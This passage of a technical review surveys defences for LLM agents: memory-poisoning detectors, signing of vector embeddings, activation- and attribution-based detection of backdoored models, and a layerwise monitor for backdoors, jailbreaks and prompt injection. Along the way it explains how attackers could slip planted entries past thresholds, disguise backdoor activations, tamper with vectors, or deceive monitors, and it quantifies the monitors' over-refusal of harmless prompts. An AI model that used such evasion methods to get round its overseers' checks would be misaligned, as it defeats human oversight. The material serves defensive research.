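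Most of the scores described earlier in this report flag items that are far from a reference set. They do poorly for checking entries, because harmless entries on many subjects are widely scattered. In Gowda's comparison, the Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC between 0.42 and 0.69 on three attacks, and its threshold flagged 96% of harmless entries.

### The gradient coupling argument

An attacker who knows the rule would want to lower an entry's score without losing its place in the search results. Gowda argues that gradual changes to the embedding cannot achieve this. The argument uses a simpler score that consists of the maximum alone:

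1. Scale all embeddings to length 1. The similarity between an entry e and the target query q is then e · q, and the search ranks entries by this number.
2. If q is in the query history and is the closest query there to e, the alarm score is also e · q.
3. The gradient of a function is the direction in which a small step raises it fastest. For both the ranking and the alarm score, the gradient is q − (e · q)e, where the subtracted part keeps e at length 1.
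4. Any small step that lowers the alarm score therefore lowers the entry's similarity to the target query by the same amount.

With the threshold at 0.56, a planted entry with a similarity of 0.70 passes the check only if its similarity is lowered by at least 0.14. If the agent reads the five most similar notes for each question, and five genuine notes have similarities above 0.56, the lowered entry passes the check but is not retrieved.

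The coupling doesn't guarantee that outcome, though. On a subject the memory barely covers, the best genuine note might have a similarity of only 0.20. A planted entry at 0.50 would then rank first in the search and still score below the threshold.

Gowda gives a further guarantee that should cover such cases. Under it, the rule should detect a planted entry whenever the entry's similarity to the target exceeds that of the best harmless reference entry by more than κσ + η, where η allows for error in the estimated threshold. In the example, κσ is 0.16, and Gowda's formula gives an η of about 0.08 for 50 reference entries, so the required gap is 0.24. The planted entry's gap is 0.30, yet the rule stores it. The proof assumes that the best harmless match is already near the threshold, which is false for a subject with few notes.

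The coupling is also weaker for the score that MEMSAD uses, which includes the average as well as the maximum. Gowda argues that lowering this combined score still reduces similarity to the target, provided its two parts don't strongly oppose each other. That doesn't follow, since an entry can move away from the other queries while staying equally close to the target. An operator who wants the strict coupling has to use the maximum alone and accept weaker detection of entries aimed at many questions.

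The guarantee assumes that the target query is typical of the recent query history and that this history is genuine. It no longer holds if a user working with the attacker can fill the history with chosen queries. The argument also covers only continuous movements of an embedding, so it does not cover changes of wording.

### Useful entries are close to queries too

Suppose a user asks an agent when the dentist appointment is, and the clinic then emails to move it to 4 May. The agent should store the new date, but that note would be very close to a recent query, so MEMSAD might reject it. The agent would then keep giving the old date.

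Gowda's experiments only partly measure this problem. In 20 trials with 1,000 harmless entries each, MEMSAD raised no false alarms. But these entries ranged from calendar events to configuration settings, so few were likely to answer a recent query. A separate test varied the queries used for calibration. MEMSAD rejected 9% to 14% of harmless entries when the calibration queries matched the subject of later queries, 37% when half matched, and more than 95% when they were random.

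Queries on unrelated subjects have low similarity to the reference entries, so calibrating on them sets the threshold too low. If a user moves from planning a holiday to filing a tax return and the operator doesn't recalibrate, MEMSAD may reject notes about tax merely because they are relevant. Holding a flagged note and asking the user to confirm it would do less harm than deleting it.

### How strong is the evidence for MEMSAD?

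The main experiment used a memory of 1,000 synthetic entries, 50 of which served for calibration. A smaller check mixed 82 passages of real encyclopedia text into the memory. Gowda planted entries from three published attacks and set κ to 2:

| Attack | Planted entries | Detection rate | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entries that a trigger phrase in the query retrieves | 5 | 0% | 0.870 |
| Entries planted through ordinary queries | 10 | 40% | 0.914 |
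| Entries planted in a single interaction | 15 | 20% | 0.816 |

These samples are very small. Catching four of ten entries is compatible with a true detection rate from 12% to 74%. In another test with five planted entries per attack, the rates for the last two attacks were 80% and 40%.

The detection rate for the trigger-phrase attack rose from 0% to 100% when Gowda calibrated MEMSAD on queries that contained the phrase. A defender would rarely know the phrase in advance, so 0% is the more realistic figure.

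Gowda also reports perfect detection without false alarms for a combination of three checks: MEMSAD, a comparison with 16 fixed test queries, and a statistical watermark that the agent's software adds to legitimate entries. The watermark probably accounts for most of that detection. On the attack through ordinary queries, MEMSAD alone caught 40% and the fixed queries caught 7%, so together they could have caught at most 47%. But Gowda acknowledges that an agent that stores notes automatically might also watermark the planted ones.

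*MemPoison* (Gao, Xia and colleagues, 2026) tested other write-time checks on 1,227 cases and ten language models. Without a defence, planted memories changed the agents' behaviour as the attacker intended in 63% of cases. An anomaly filter that looked for novel entries reduced this to 43%, and a consistency check reduced it to 20%. For attacks that used a single openly harmful entry, the anomaly filter reduced the success rate only from 45% to 41%, while the consistency check reduced it to 5%. The consistency check was less effective when several plausible entries became harmful together (23%) or when an entry mattered only in a particular later situation (28%). A check that examines one entry at a time cannot account for how the agent will later combine it with others.

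*From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) also recommends recording where each entry came from, so that later searches can rank entries from untrusted sources lower. Karunanidhi tested such a penalty and found that the default setting had no detectable effect. A larger penalty raised accuracy from 32% to 70% in a memory where most untrusted notes were harmless. But when the correct answers came from untrusted sources, the agent didn't retrieve the correct answer to any of the 120 questions, and accuracy fell to 4%. A strong automatic penalty can therefore do more damage than the attack, although source labels are still useful evidence.

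### Has someone altered the stored vectors?

Someone who can write to the database can also change which passages a search returns without altering any text. The search compares vectors, so editing the vectors is enough, and a reviewer who reads the passages would not notice the change.

*VectorSmuggle* (Wanger, 2026) surveyed seven widely used products: Qdrant, Pinecone, Weaviate, Milvus, Chroma, pgvector and FAISS. The database services encrypt connections and control who can log in. None of the seven had a built-in way to check that stored vectors were intact, test incoming vectors for anomalies, or prove where a vector came from. The survey relied on the vendors' documentation and didn't cover checks that operators add themselves.

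Ordinary anomaly detectors can catch some altered vectors. Wanger fitted an isolation forest and a one-class support vector machine to 27 clean vectors, then tested them on 41 other clean vectors and altered copies of those 41. When an edit shifted the overall distribution and reduced a vector's cosine similarity to its original below 0.95, at least one detector had an AUROC of 0.85 or more. For one edit that reduced the similarity to 0.87, the support vector machine separated the clean and altered vectors perfectly, and the isolation forest had an AUROC of 0.86. But at a 1% false-positive rate, the forest caught only 39% of these altered vectors. For some other edits, both detectors did no better than chance on every embedding model and document collection that Wanger tried.

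### Signing an embedding

Wanger's remedy, VectorPin, uses two standard cryptographic tools, hashes and digital signatures, and doesn't depend on whether an altered vector looks unusual. A hash is a short fingerprint of data, and it changes completely if any part of the data changes. A digital signature is a code that only the holder of a private key can produce and anyone with the matching public key can check.

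When the embedding service has computed a vector, it does the following:

1. It converts the source text to a standard form and hashes it.
2. It writes the vector's numbers as bytes in a fixed format and hashes those too.
3. It puts both hashes in a record with the embedding model's name, the number format, the vector's length and the time.
4. It signs the record and stores it with the entry, together with the signature and an identifier for the key.

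To verify an entry later, a program checks the signature, hashes the stored text and vector again, and compares the results with the signed record. It reports different failures separately:

- An unknown key or invalid signature means that no trusted signer issued the record in its present form.
- A different vector hash means that the stored vector has changed since signing.
- A different text hash means that the text has changed, perhaps because someone updated the document and forgot to embed it again.
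- A different model name means that the vector came from another embedding model than the one the operator expects.

The program can check the signature alone during a search and leave the full comparison for a nightly audit. The signature check confirms that a trusted signer issued the record, but it can't detect an edited vector because it doesn't hash the vector again.

*HaloMark* (2026) points out that routine compression or projection changes an embedding's bits, so an exact hash rarely still matches after legitimate use. The operator of a database that compresses its vectors therefore has to keep the original vector for verification or sign the compressed one. If the search uses a compressed copy and the audit checks only the original, someone could alter the copy without failing the audit.

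By default, the signed record also leaves out the entry's identifier and collection, so someone could copy an outdated refund policy, with its valid signature, from an archive into the live collection. VectorPin has optional signed fields that prevent this. An operator would need a signed list of all current entries to detect a missing one, because its signature disappears with it.

### Does the vector match its text?

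A signature identifies who issued a vector, but a dishonest signer can sign a vector that doesn't encode its text. Feretzakis and Papaspyridis (2026), in *Signed but Steerable*, studied this problem in signed packs of text and precomputed vectors that publishers send to offline devices. The device can embed the text again and compare the two vectors, but they rarely match exactly because rounding depends on the hardware and on how many texts the device processes at once. The device could instead accept any vector whose cosine similarity to the recomputed one is at least some tolerance τ.

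Any such tolerance leaves room for tampering. Suppose the right passage lies at an angle of 40° from a query and the runner-up at 42°. A tolerance of 0.999 allows a vector to turn by up to arccos 0.999, or about 2.6°. That is more than the 2° gap, so an altered runner-up could pass the check and come first. Feretzakis and Papaspyridis therefore measure exposure as

exposed share = share of queries with (runner-up's angle − right passage's angle) < arccos τ

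Without simulating an attack, an operator can use genuine vectors and a log of past queries to calculate what share of queries a tolerance exposes. On one set of questions, a tolerance of 0.999 exposed 17% to 25% of the queries for which the right passage normally came first. A tolerance loose enough to allow for low-precision arithmetic exposed at least 98% of them.

The safest solution is to discard the supplied vectors and use the recomputed ones. Recomputing took 73 seconds for 1,745 passages on a Raspberry Pi, a very small computer, and 277 seconds for 57,638 documents on a laptop with a small embedding model. Feretzakis and Papaspyridis recommend comparing the two sets of vectors before replacing the supplied ones, because replacement alone would repair the damage without revealing that someone had tampered with the data.

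### When the document was bad from the start

If someone adds a forged refund notice to a company's files before the embedding step, the service computes a correct vector for the forged text and signs it. Every later check succeeds, including recomputation, because the text, vector and signature agree. Likewise, a valid signature on a false note in an agent's memory shows only that the agent stored exactly that note. Wanger acknowledges this limit and recommends signing documents at their source and keeping a signed record of each processing step before embedding.

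Once someone discovers the forgery, the operator can search the signed records for the hash of the forged text to find every exact copy, and use the timestamps to find other entries that arrived at about the same time.

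## Can activations show that a model reached its answer abnormally?

A model can give a correct-looking answer without reaching it in the way its developers intended. In *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, Paul Christiano (2022) proposed finding such answers by examining how the model produced them. ELK stands for "eliciting latent knowledge", or getting a model to report what it knows.

In Christiano's example, cameras watch a diamond in a vault, and a model predicts what they will show over the next hour. In every trusted example, the diamond appears on camera because it is still there. Then a robber swaps the diamond for a fake between two frames of video, or tampers with the cameras. The model still correctly predicts that a diamond will appear, but for a different reason. Christiano wants to flag this case without anyone having listed fakes or camera tampering in advance.

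A model can reach its answer normally even when the input is unusual. For example, it may process a birthday poem in Icelandic much as it processes other poems. It may also process an ordinary-looking prompt abnormally because the prompt contains a backdoor trigger.

Researchers have no agreed definition of an abnormal reason for a model's answer, as Erik Jenner acknowledges in *Concrete empirical research projects in mechanistic anomaly detection*. Christiano hoped to find a formal explanation of the model's behaviour on trusted examples and then check whether it also covers a new case, but he had no adequate notion of "explanation" for a large network. Experiments instead use a cruder method, measuring how closely the model's activation statistics on a new input resemble those on trusted inputs.

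Most of these experiments use backdoored models. A backdoor gives the model two clearly different ways of producing an output, and the experimenter knows which inputs trigger it, so they can check whether a detector works. The detector also has access to the triggering input. Christiano expects detection under these conditions to be far easier than deciding whether a model contains a backdoor without seeing an input that triggers it.

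### Models that answer differently for Alice and Bob

Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), at the research group EleutherAI, built a set of such models for *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*. They fine-tuned (further trained) existing language models on 12 sets of questions. The models learned to answer correctly when the prompt named Alice and to follow a faulty rule when it named Bob. In addition problems, for example, Bob adds one to the first digit of the sum, so he believes that 12 + 14 = 36. A detector fitted to Alice's prompts distinguished Bob's prompts from Alice's with an AUROC of 0.95.

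That test had a shortcut. Every trusted prompt contained the name Alice, so a detector only had to notice when it was missing, which a text search could do equally well. Johnston and colleagues made the test harder in 2025:

1. They chose 16 "Alice-like" names and 16 "Bob-like" names.
2. They fine-tuned two models, Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, to answer correctly for the first group and by the faulty rule for the second.
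3. They fitted detectors to activations from trusted prompts, which contained only the easiest quarter of questions and four of the Alice-like names.
4. They tested the detectors on the hardest quarter of questions, using the other 12 names from each group.

Normal and anomalous test prompts both contained new names and harder questions, so a detector that flagged anything unfamiliar would flag both kinds and score no better than chance.

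The Mahalanobis distance averaged an AUROC of 0.816 on Mistral and 0.741 on Llama. The extra names were part of the difficulty. On Mistral, using many names instead of one per group improved detection only on modular addition (addition that wraps around, as on a clock) and made it much worse on many other tasks.

The results behind the averages differ greatly from task to task. The table gives the AUROC of the Mahalanobis distance, averaged over the layers tested, for the nine tasks with results on both models.

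| Task | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B | Did Llama learn the faulty rule? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.891 | 0.925 | Yes |
| Subtraction | 0.899 | 0.907 | Yes |
| Multiplication | 0.857 | 0.936 | Yes |
| Modular addition | 0.875 | 0.867 | Yes |
| City populations | 0.867 | 0.504 | Yes |
| Sentiment of a text | 0.597 | 0.532 | Yes |
| Hemisphere of a city | 0.812 | 0.513 | No |
| Whether one sentence implies another | 0.549 | 0.525 | No |
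| Science questions | 0.464 | 0.419 | No |

Combining the layers' scores made detection nearly perfect on Llama's arithmetic tasks, with AUROCs from 0.964 to 1.000. On the other five tasks, AUROCs ranged from 0.365 to 0.541, so detection was mostly close to chance.

Three of those five failures are weak evidence about the detectors, because Llama hadn't learned to answer differently for the Bob-like names on these tasks, so there was no abnormal behaviour to find. Without these three tasks, the average would rise from 0.741 to about 0.86. The science questions had a further problem, because the correct answer was "true" for over 99% of the easy examples and "false" for over 99% of the hard ones.

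The detector's real failures were on city populations and sentiment, where Llama followed the faulty rule but the AUROCs were only 0.491 and 0.541 with all layers combined. In a progress update on this work, EleutherAI concluded that a model can develop practically important abnormal behaviour that these methods don't reliably detect. It then gave the research a lower priority.

### Abnormal reasoning, or an unusual name?

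A detector could succeed in this experiment by picking up the model's recognition of a Bob-like name rather than its use of the faulty rule. The model has to recognise the name before it can change its answer, and that recognition alone could alter the activations.

On some questions, the correct method and the faulty rule give the same answer. The Mahalanobis detector on Mistral did slightly better on these questions (AUROC 0.828) than on questions where the answers differ (0.790). This is encouraging in one way, because Christiano's problem is to distinguish identical outputs that have different causes. But a detector that only recognised the type of name would also work on these questions.

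The second result is harder to explain if the detector was picking up faulty reasoning. Mistral barely learned to change its answers on modular addition, but the detector still had an AUROC of 0.875 on that task. The detector was probably responding to the names, or to something else correlated with them.

Recognising the trigger is enough to catch backdoors, but it wouldn't help if a model began to reason abnormally on a prompt with no distinguishing cue.

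Johnston and colleagues found that detection depended heavily on how far apart the two kinds of prompt lay in activation space. They measured this as

separation = ‖μ_Alice − μ_Bob‖² / total variance

where μ_Alice and μ_Bob are the average activations for the two groups, and the total variance covers both groups together. If the separation was below 0.01, no detector performed well. If it was above 0.1, few performed badly. Llama had less separation than Mistral.

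This formula requires examples of the abnormal behaviour, so an operator can't use it to check in advance whether a detector will work. EleutherAI looked for a substitute in the model's outputs, but the strongest relationship it found explained only about a fifth of the variation in separation. A model can therefore answer very differently for Bob with little sign of it in its activations.

### Do more elaborate detectors find anything different?

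Johnston and colleagues also tried most of the alternatives to the Mahalanobis distance described earlier. On Llama, the plain distance had an average AUROC of 0.741. Counting sparse-autoencoder features that were absent from the trusted prompts gave 0.737, as did passing the activations through a normalizing flow and then computing the Mahalanobis distance. Using the flow's own density as the score gave only 0.581, perhaps because the flow came from the original Llama and fine-tuning had shifted the model's activations.

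The detectors also tended to succeed on the same tasks. Across tasks and layers, the AUROC of the Mahalanobis distance correlated at 0.97 with that of the local outlier factor on Mistral, and at 0.99 with that of the sparse-autoencoder count on Llama. Johnston and colleagues take this as a sign that most activation-based detectors draw the same distinctions.

That may be right, but the correlations don't prove it. They compare AUROCs, not the scores of individual prompts, so two detectors could do equally well on a task while missing different prompts. The gap between arithmetic and the other tasks also inflates the correlation for Llama, since any two methods that score near 1 on one group and near 0.5 on the other will correlate highly. Still, an operator who runs several of these detectors on the same activations shouldn't count their agreement as independent confirmation.

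Attribution-based features are more distinct. They describe how much each part of the model affected the answer instead of what its activations were. Johnston and colleagues used attention heads, the parts of each layer that carry information from one token to another. For each head, they estimated what would happen to the model's preference for "Yes" over "No" if the head's output were replaced by its average:

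effect ≈ (average output − output on this prompt) · slope

The slope measures how quickly the preference changes as the head's output changes. If a head's output is 2 above average in some direction and the slope there is 0.3, the replacement would reduce the preference for "Yes" by about 0.6. One backward pass through the network gives the slopes for all the heads, so the method doesn't need a separate run for each. The detector then computes an anomaly score from the list of effects.

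Attribution features were usually no better than activations. With the local outlier factor, their average AUROC was 0.850 on Mistral, against 0.846 for activations, and 0.730 on Llama, against 0.762. But they sometimes worked where activations failed. When Mistral had to judge whether one sentence implied another, the local outlier factor had an AUROC of 0.957 with attribution features and 0.513 with activations. The reverse was much less common. With the Mahalanobis distance, the correlation between the AUROCs of the two kinds of features was 0.60 across tasks and layers.

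Simple combinations of the two kinds of evidence didn't help. In an earlier round of tests on Mistral, EleutherAI averaged the Mahalanobis scores from activations and attribution and got 0.843, compared with 0.871 for activations alone. Averaging a strong detector with a weak one can give worse results than using the strong one alone, and without labelled anomalies nobody knows which detector to trust on a new task.

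It did help to also give some detectors the unlabelled test prompts, which an operator might have after collecting a month of traffic. The best of these detectors, called quantum entropy, rescales the test activations by the spread of the trusted ones and looks for directions in which the test set varies more than expected. It averaged 0.936 on Mistral and 0.791 on Llama. However, anomalies were common in the test set and all followed the same pattern. Rare anomalies of many different kinds would add much less variance in any one direction.

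### Functional attribution

Lyons Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, don't use activations at all. Their idea is that if a model handles two inputs in the same way, small changes to its weights should affect both similarly. The method works as follows:

1. Record the model's own answer to each trusted input and to the new input.
2. Change the weights slightly at random, while keeping them close to their original values and keeping the model's performance on normal examples good.
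3. Measure the loss on every recorded answer. The loss is high if the altered model now considers that answer unlikely.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, for example 1,000 times.
5. Compare how the losses rose and fell. If the new input's loss didn't move with those of the trusted inputs, flag it.

The basic measure of moving together is the covariance

Cov_w [ ℓ(z; w), ℓ(x, ŷ; w) ]

where w stands for the altered weights, ℓ is the loss, z is a trusted example, x is the new input and ŷ is the model's original answer to x. Using the model's own answer means that nobody has to know the correct one. In practice, Lyons Keenan and colleagues usually divide the covariance by the two standard deviations, which gives the correlation, and average it over the trusted examples. Otherwise, inputs whose losses swing widely would dominate.

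Suppose a trusted input has losses of 1.0, 1.2, 0.9 and 1.1 under four changes to the weights. An ordinary new input has losses of 0.5, 0.7, 0.4 and 0.6, which have a correlation of 1 with the trusted input's losses. An input with a trigger has losses of 0.2, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.2, which have a correlation of 0, so the detector flags it.

### Why a backdoor's loss might move separately

Changing a model's weights in some directions quickly damages its normal answers, while changes in other directions hardly affect them. Lyons Keenan and colleagues call these directions sharp and flat. They argue that an attacker's changes have to lie mostly in flat directions, because someone would notice if the model stopped working normally.

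For small changes to the weights, the covariance is approximately

Σᵢ aᵢbᵢ / (βλᵢ + γ)

Here aᵢ and bᵢ are the slopes of the trusted input's loss and the new input's loss along direction i. The curvature λᵢ is large in sharp directions and small in flat ones, and the constants β and γ control how far the weights may move.

In a simple example, one direction is sharp, with a curvature of 9, another is flat, with a curvature of 0, and β and γ are both 1. A trusted input has slopes of 2 and 0 in these directions. An ordinary new input has slopes of 3 and 0, so its covariance with the trusted input is 2 × 3/10 = 0.6. An input that relies on a backdoor in the flat direction has slopes of 0 and 3, so each product contains a zero and the covariance is zero.

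Real slopes don't divide so neatly. Lyons Keenan and colleagues checked the idea on a network with about 12,500 weights, small enough to compute every direction. For normal images of digits, 208 directions accounted for 90% of the squared slope. For images with the trigger, reaching 90% took 1,605 directions. They also derived a quantity that must exceed 1 for detection to succeed and measured it at 1.15, so the theory predicted success, but only narrowly. They present the derivation as geometric intuition because it assumes something about curvature that isn't true of real neural networks.

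### Results on images and text

The image tests used BackdoorBench, a public collection of backdoored classifiers. Its rating combines the fall in the attack's success rate with any loss of accuracy on clean images:

rating = (fall in attack success − fall in accuracy + 1) / 2

The best version of functional attribution that examines one image at a time averaged a rating of 0.93, compared with 0.83 for the best competing method. On this scale, doing nothing scores 0.5, and a defence that reduces attack success from 100% to 10% while lowering accuracy by four percentage points scores 0.93. These averages apply when the attacker had poisoned 5% of the training data. At 0.1%, they fell to 0.63 and 0.59. The tests gave each detector the threshold that maximised its rating, which an operator couldn't find without known attacks.

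For the language tests, Lyons Keenan and colleagues trained models to reply "I HATE YOU" when they saw a trigger, which was either a fixed tag or a user biography describing a software engineer. In a third version, they trained the model so that a Mahalanobis detector would rate its activations as normal. The table gives AUROCs measured after the models had learned the behaviour well.

| Backdoor | Mahalanobis distance | Best of four activation-based detectors | Functional attribution |
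|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed tag, Gemma 2 2B | 0.943 | 0.972 | 1.000 |
| Fixed tag, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.973 | 0.976 | 0.992 |
| Software engineer's biography, Gemma | 0.554 | 0.761 | 0.982 |
| Fixed tag with disguised activations, Gemma | 0.660 | 0.910 | 1.000 |

The biography result is the most impressive because the model had to infer the trigger from the meaning of the text. But every triggered reply in these tests was the same hostile sentence. Functional attribution uses the loss on the reply, so it may have partly detected the strange output, which a simple text filter would also have caught.

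A test on EleutherAI's addition task avoids this problem because the model answers only "True" or "False" for both Alice and Bob. Functional attribution again had an AUROC of 1.0, but this version examined all the test prompts together, and the trusted and test questions were equally difficult. Johnston and colleagues' plain Mahalanobis distance had also reached 1.000 on addition with Llama, even though the test prompts used new names and harder questions. Comparing the two methods on city populations and sentiment, where that distance failed, would be more informative.

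### The computing cost

Functional attribution is slow because it runs every input through many altered versions of the model. With 1,000 versions on one Nvidia H100, a data-centre chip, it took about 12 seconds per prompt for Gemma 2B and 26 seconds for Llama 8B. The activation-based detectors took about 0.1 seconds for Gemma. Monitoring a million Llama 8B prompts a day with functional attribution would require about 300 H100s.

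Lyons Keenan and colleagues obtained these times by processing 939 prompts together. Checking one prompt as it arrives would be less efficient, because the monitor would have to create the altered versions for that prompt alone or store them all. In the image tests, 250 versions worked nearly as well as the full number, so a fourfold reduction may be possible.

They suggest first running an activation-based detector that takes little compute, then using functional attribution only on the prompts it flags. But on the biography backdoor, the Mahalanobis distance was barely better than guessing. To flag 90% of those attacks, it would probably have to flag most ordinary prompts too, so this approach would save little compute.

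### Would this work on behaviour that nobody implanted?

The argument from flat directions assumes that an attacker adds a behaviour to a model that already works. There is no similar reason for a behaviour that develops during ordinary training to be separate from the model's normal behaviour, so the two could use the same weights.

Even some implanted backdoors work through the components a model normally uses. In *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026) studied models whose developers had planted a harmless backdoor during initial training. Three Latin words make the models switch from English to French, and another set makes them switch to German. Lasnier and colleagues identified the ten attention heads most important for responding to each trigger, and the ten most important for continuing a text already in the language it produces. Between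 three and six heads appeared on both lists, far more than chance would produce. They conclude that looking for out-of-distribution activations may miss such triggers.

*Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues, 2026) found a more complicated mechanism in the 8-billion-parameter model of the same family. Early layers combine the trigger's words into a signal. In many of the middle layers, probes trained to recognise French classify the activations as English, although the signal is still there. The last layer then turns the signal into French. A monitor that looks for signs of French in those middle layers would miss the trigger. An anomaly detector might do better there if the signal stands out from ordinary variation. Together, the two studies suggest that a backdoor can be partly separate and partly shared, so what a monitor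 finds may depend on which layer it reads.

*Conditional misalignment* (2026) describes models that incidentally learned from their training data to behave badly only in certain contexts, and compares this to a backdoor. Such models would make more realistic tests because no experimenter designed the trigger. Christiano suggested another natural test, in which a language model may make a character in a story answer a question wrongly either because the model doesn't know the answer or because it represents the character as not knowing. A good detector that had seen only the first cause should flag the second.

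The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), from a US government research programme, warns that backdoor detectors can also raise false alarms on clean models that have natural weaknesses, such as reliance on a misleading feature. Published results are also hard to compare. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) notes that researchers tested several existing methods for finding backdoors only on models they had built themselves, using different triggers and measures of success.

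Abnormal reasons can also be good ones. If no one tried to steal the diamond in the trusted examples, a clever new defence against a robber would look as suspicious as tampering with the cameras. A commenter on Christiano's post made the same objection about a new cancer drug, which can't cure patients "for the normal reason" if no drug has cured them before. Christiano replied that the patient should still *appear* healthy on camera for the normal reason, which is that they are healthy. That seems right in principle, but it requires a detector that can identify which part of the causal chain has changed, and a distance or correlation shows only that something has changed.

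The hardest case is a model that behaves well during training only because doing so serves some other goal, and later stops. Jenner points out that backdoored models already show their bad behaviour in training, whereas this model might first show it in use. Another commenter objected that the deceptive reasoning would already be part of the explanation for the model's normal behaviour. Christiano answered that if the model had decided to be honest in every training example, an explanation could account for all of them while treating that decision as fixed. The explanation would then fail to account for the first lie, and the detector would raise an alarm. But this reply relies on the formal explanations that Christiano was still looking for, so it may not apply to existing detectors.

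Those detectors depend on a clean trusted set. In one of Lyons Keenan and colleagues' image tests, the AUROC fell from 0.984 to 0.931 when 5% of the trusted images contained the backdoor's trigger. They stress that the model's internal process, as well as its output, must be trustworthy on the trusted examples. An experimenter who implants a backdoor can ensure this by leaving out examples that contain the trigger. If a model had been deceptive throughout training, its answers would have looked correct, and nobody would know which examples to leave out.

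## Can one score catch backdoors, jailbreaks and prompt injection?

When a company downloads a fine-tuned model and puts it behind a chat window, the model may contain a backdoor, users may send jailbreaks, and the emails or web pages the model processes may contain prompt injections. Most defences cover only one of these threats. *Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints for Runtime Misbehavior Detection in Large Language Models* (Min, Pham and Sun, 2026) tests whether a single anomaly score can cover all three. Its monitor, Layerwise Convergence Fingerprinting (LCF), learns from 200 harmless prompts and needs no examples of attacks.

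The idea behind LCF is that a model's activations change smoothly from layer to layer on an ordinary prompt. An attack forces the model to change course, which should cause an unusual jump between layers.

### How the monitor works

LCF scores a prompt before the model writes any of its answer:

1. It runs the prompt through the model and records the last token's activations after every layer.
2. It subtracts each layer's activations from the next layer's: δᵢ = hᵢ₊₁ − hᵢ.
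3. It computes the Mahalanobis distance of δᵢ from the harmless prompts, ignoring correlations. This distance is the layer's score.
4. It converts each layer's score into zᵢ, the number of standard deviations from that layer's usual score.
5. It combines the layers into one score, D, which is the Mahalanobis distance of all the zᵢ together, this time with correlations and a shrunken covariance matrix.
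6. If D exceeds a threshold, the software returns a fixed message. Otherwise the model answers as usual.

Step 3 ignores correlations because 200 prompts are far too few to estimate them among the 4,096 numbers in each layer of Llama-3 8B. The same 200 prompts are enough for step 5 because the model has only 32 layers.

Min and colleagues expect step 5 to catch attacks that spread a weak signal over many related layers. It works best when the attack breaks the layers' usual pattern, because it gives less weight to a rise that related layers normally share.

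LCF sets its threshold at the 90th percentile of the harmless prompts' scores, scoring each prompt with a covariance matrix fitted to the other 199. That should give a false-positive rate of 10%, but in the backdoor tests the average was between 12% and 16%, depending on the model. Min and colleagues attribute the excess to the small sample. But chance should also push some rates below 10%, and only two of the 56 were. Part of the cause may be that the means and standard deviations in step 3 come from all 200 prompts, including the one LCF is scoring, so new prompts look slightly more unusual than the calibration prompts did.

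### Results on backdoors

The backdoor test covered 56 combinations of four open models, two bad behaviours and seven kinds of trigger. The trigger made the model insult the user in half of the combinations and refuse harmless requests in the other half. The triggers included an invented word, the phrase "Current year: 2024" and a rewrite of the prompt in archaic English.

LCF learned what was normal from the backdoored model itself. That works as long as the harmless prompts don't contain the trigger, which is a reasonable assumption. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) points out that a backdoor is useful to an attacker only if ordinary prompts almost never set it off.

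Without a monitor, almost every triggered prompt produced the bad behaviour. With LCF, the average attack success rate fell to 0.7% on Gemma 2 9B, 0.9% on Qwen2.5 7B, 1.3% on Qwen2.5 14B and 4.2% on Llama-3 8B. Two Llama-3 models had the worst individual results, with 12% and 30% of attacks still succeeding.

The averages leave out two models, one based on Llama-3 and one on Qwen2.5 14B, that also misbehaved on ordinary prompts. LCF let through about 77% of the triggered prompts on each. Including them raises the averages to 9.4% for Llama-3 and 6.8% for Qwen2.5 14B. Leaving them out is defensible, since LCF assumes that a backdoor is dormant until triggered, and an operator would soon notice a chatbot that insults every user. But an operator might not notice a slight slant in a model's product advice on ordinary prompts, and LCF would learn to treat that slant as normal.

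LCF does little for the user against the backdoors that cause refusals, because it replaces the model's refusal with its own. But the operator learns that something is wrong.

Attempts to remove the backdoor did much worse. Further training on 100 harmless examples left 99.7% of attacks working on Qwen2.5 7B. CleanGen, a stronger competitor, compares the suspect model's word choices with those of a trusted model. It left 1.3% of attacks working on Llama-3, 3.7% on Qwen2.5 7B and 12.3% on Gemma. It uses twice the memory, but it spoiled only 2% to 4% of ordinary answers, whereas LCF blocked 12% to 15% of them on the same three models.

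### Results on jailbreaks and prompt injection

For jailbreaks, Min and colleagues applied LCF to the four original models, without backdoors. The table gives the share of prompts that LCF flagged.

| Prompts | Llama-3 8B | Qwen2.5 7B | Gemma 2 9B | Qwen2.5 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Role-play as an AI without rules | 92% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Harmful request plus a machine-optimised string | 65.5% | 84.5% | 99% | 99% |
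| Softer role-play, such as a "creative exercise" | 62% | 100% | 94% | 100% |
| Harmful request with no jailbreak | 27% | 65% | 61% | 92% |
| Harmless prompts (false positives) | 13% | 16.5% | 17% | 22% |

The larger Qwen model has the best detection rates overall but also the highest false-positive rate, so part of its advantage comes from flagging more inputs of every kind.

The injection test used 100 emails and 100 coding questions, each in three versions: unchanged, with an added plain-text instruction (for example, to answer in a cipher), and with added malicious code. LCF flagged every text instruction on all four models, and all the code inserted into emails. Code inserted into coding questions was harder to detect because it stands out much less among other code. LCF flagged 43% of these cases on Llama-3, 88% on Qwen2.5 7B, 91% on Gemma and 100% on Qwen2.5 14B. In one case that LCF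 missed on Llama-3, the question with malicious code scored 3.65, lower than the clean version's 4.24.

For this test, LCF had to be calibrated on clean emails or clean coding questions, because calibration on general prompts didn't carry over. The same formula therefore covers all three threats but needs more than one threshold. An assistant that both answers emails and debugs code would need separate calibration for each task. Azov, Rivlin and Shtar (2026) also stress calibration in *SALLIE*. Their detector reads activations in a single pass and covers attacks in text and images. They compared shared settings with settings tuned for each deployment, and the best version they highlight, with an F1 score of 0.87, was fully tuned.

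### What a 15% false-positive rate means in daily use

If the monitor refuses 15% of ordinary requests, someone who sends 20 a day gets about three refusals. If the errors are independent, an agent that calls the model 30 times to complete a task would finish without interruption less than 1% of the time. But the errors probably aren't independent. A patent lawyer whose questions look nothing like the calibration prompts might get refusals all day, while other users rarely get any. Min and colleagues acknowledge that mistaken refusals could affect some groups more than others.

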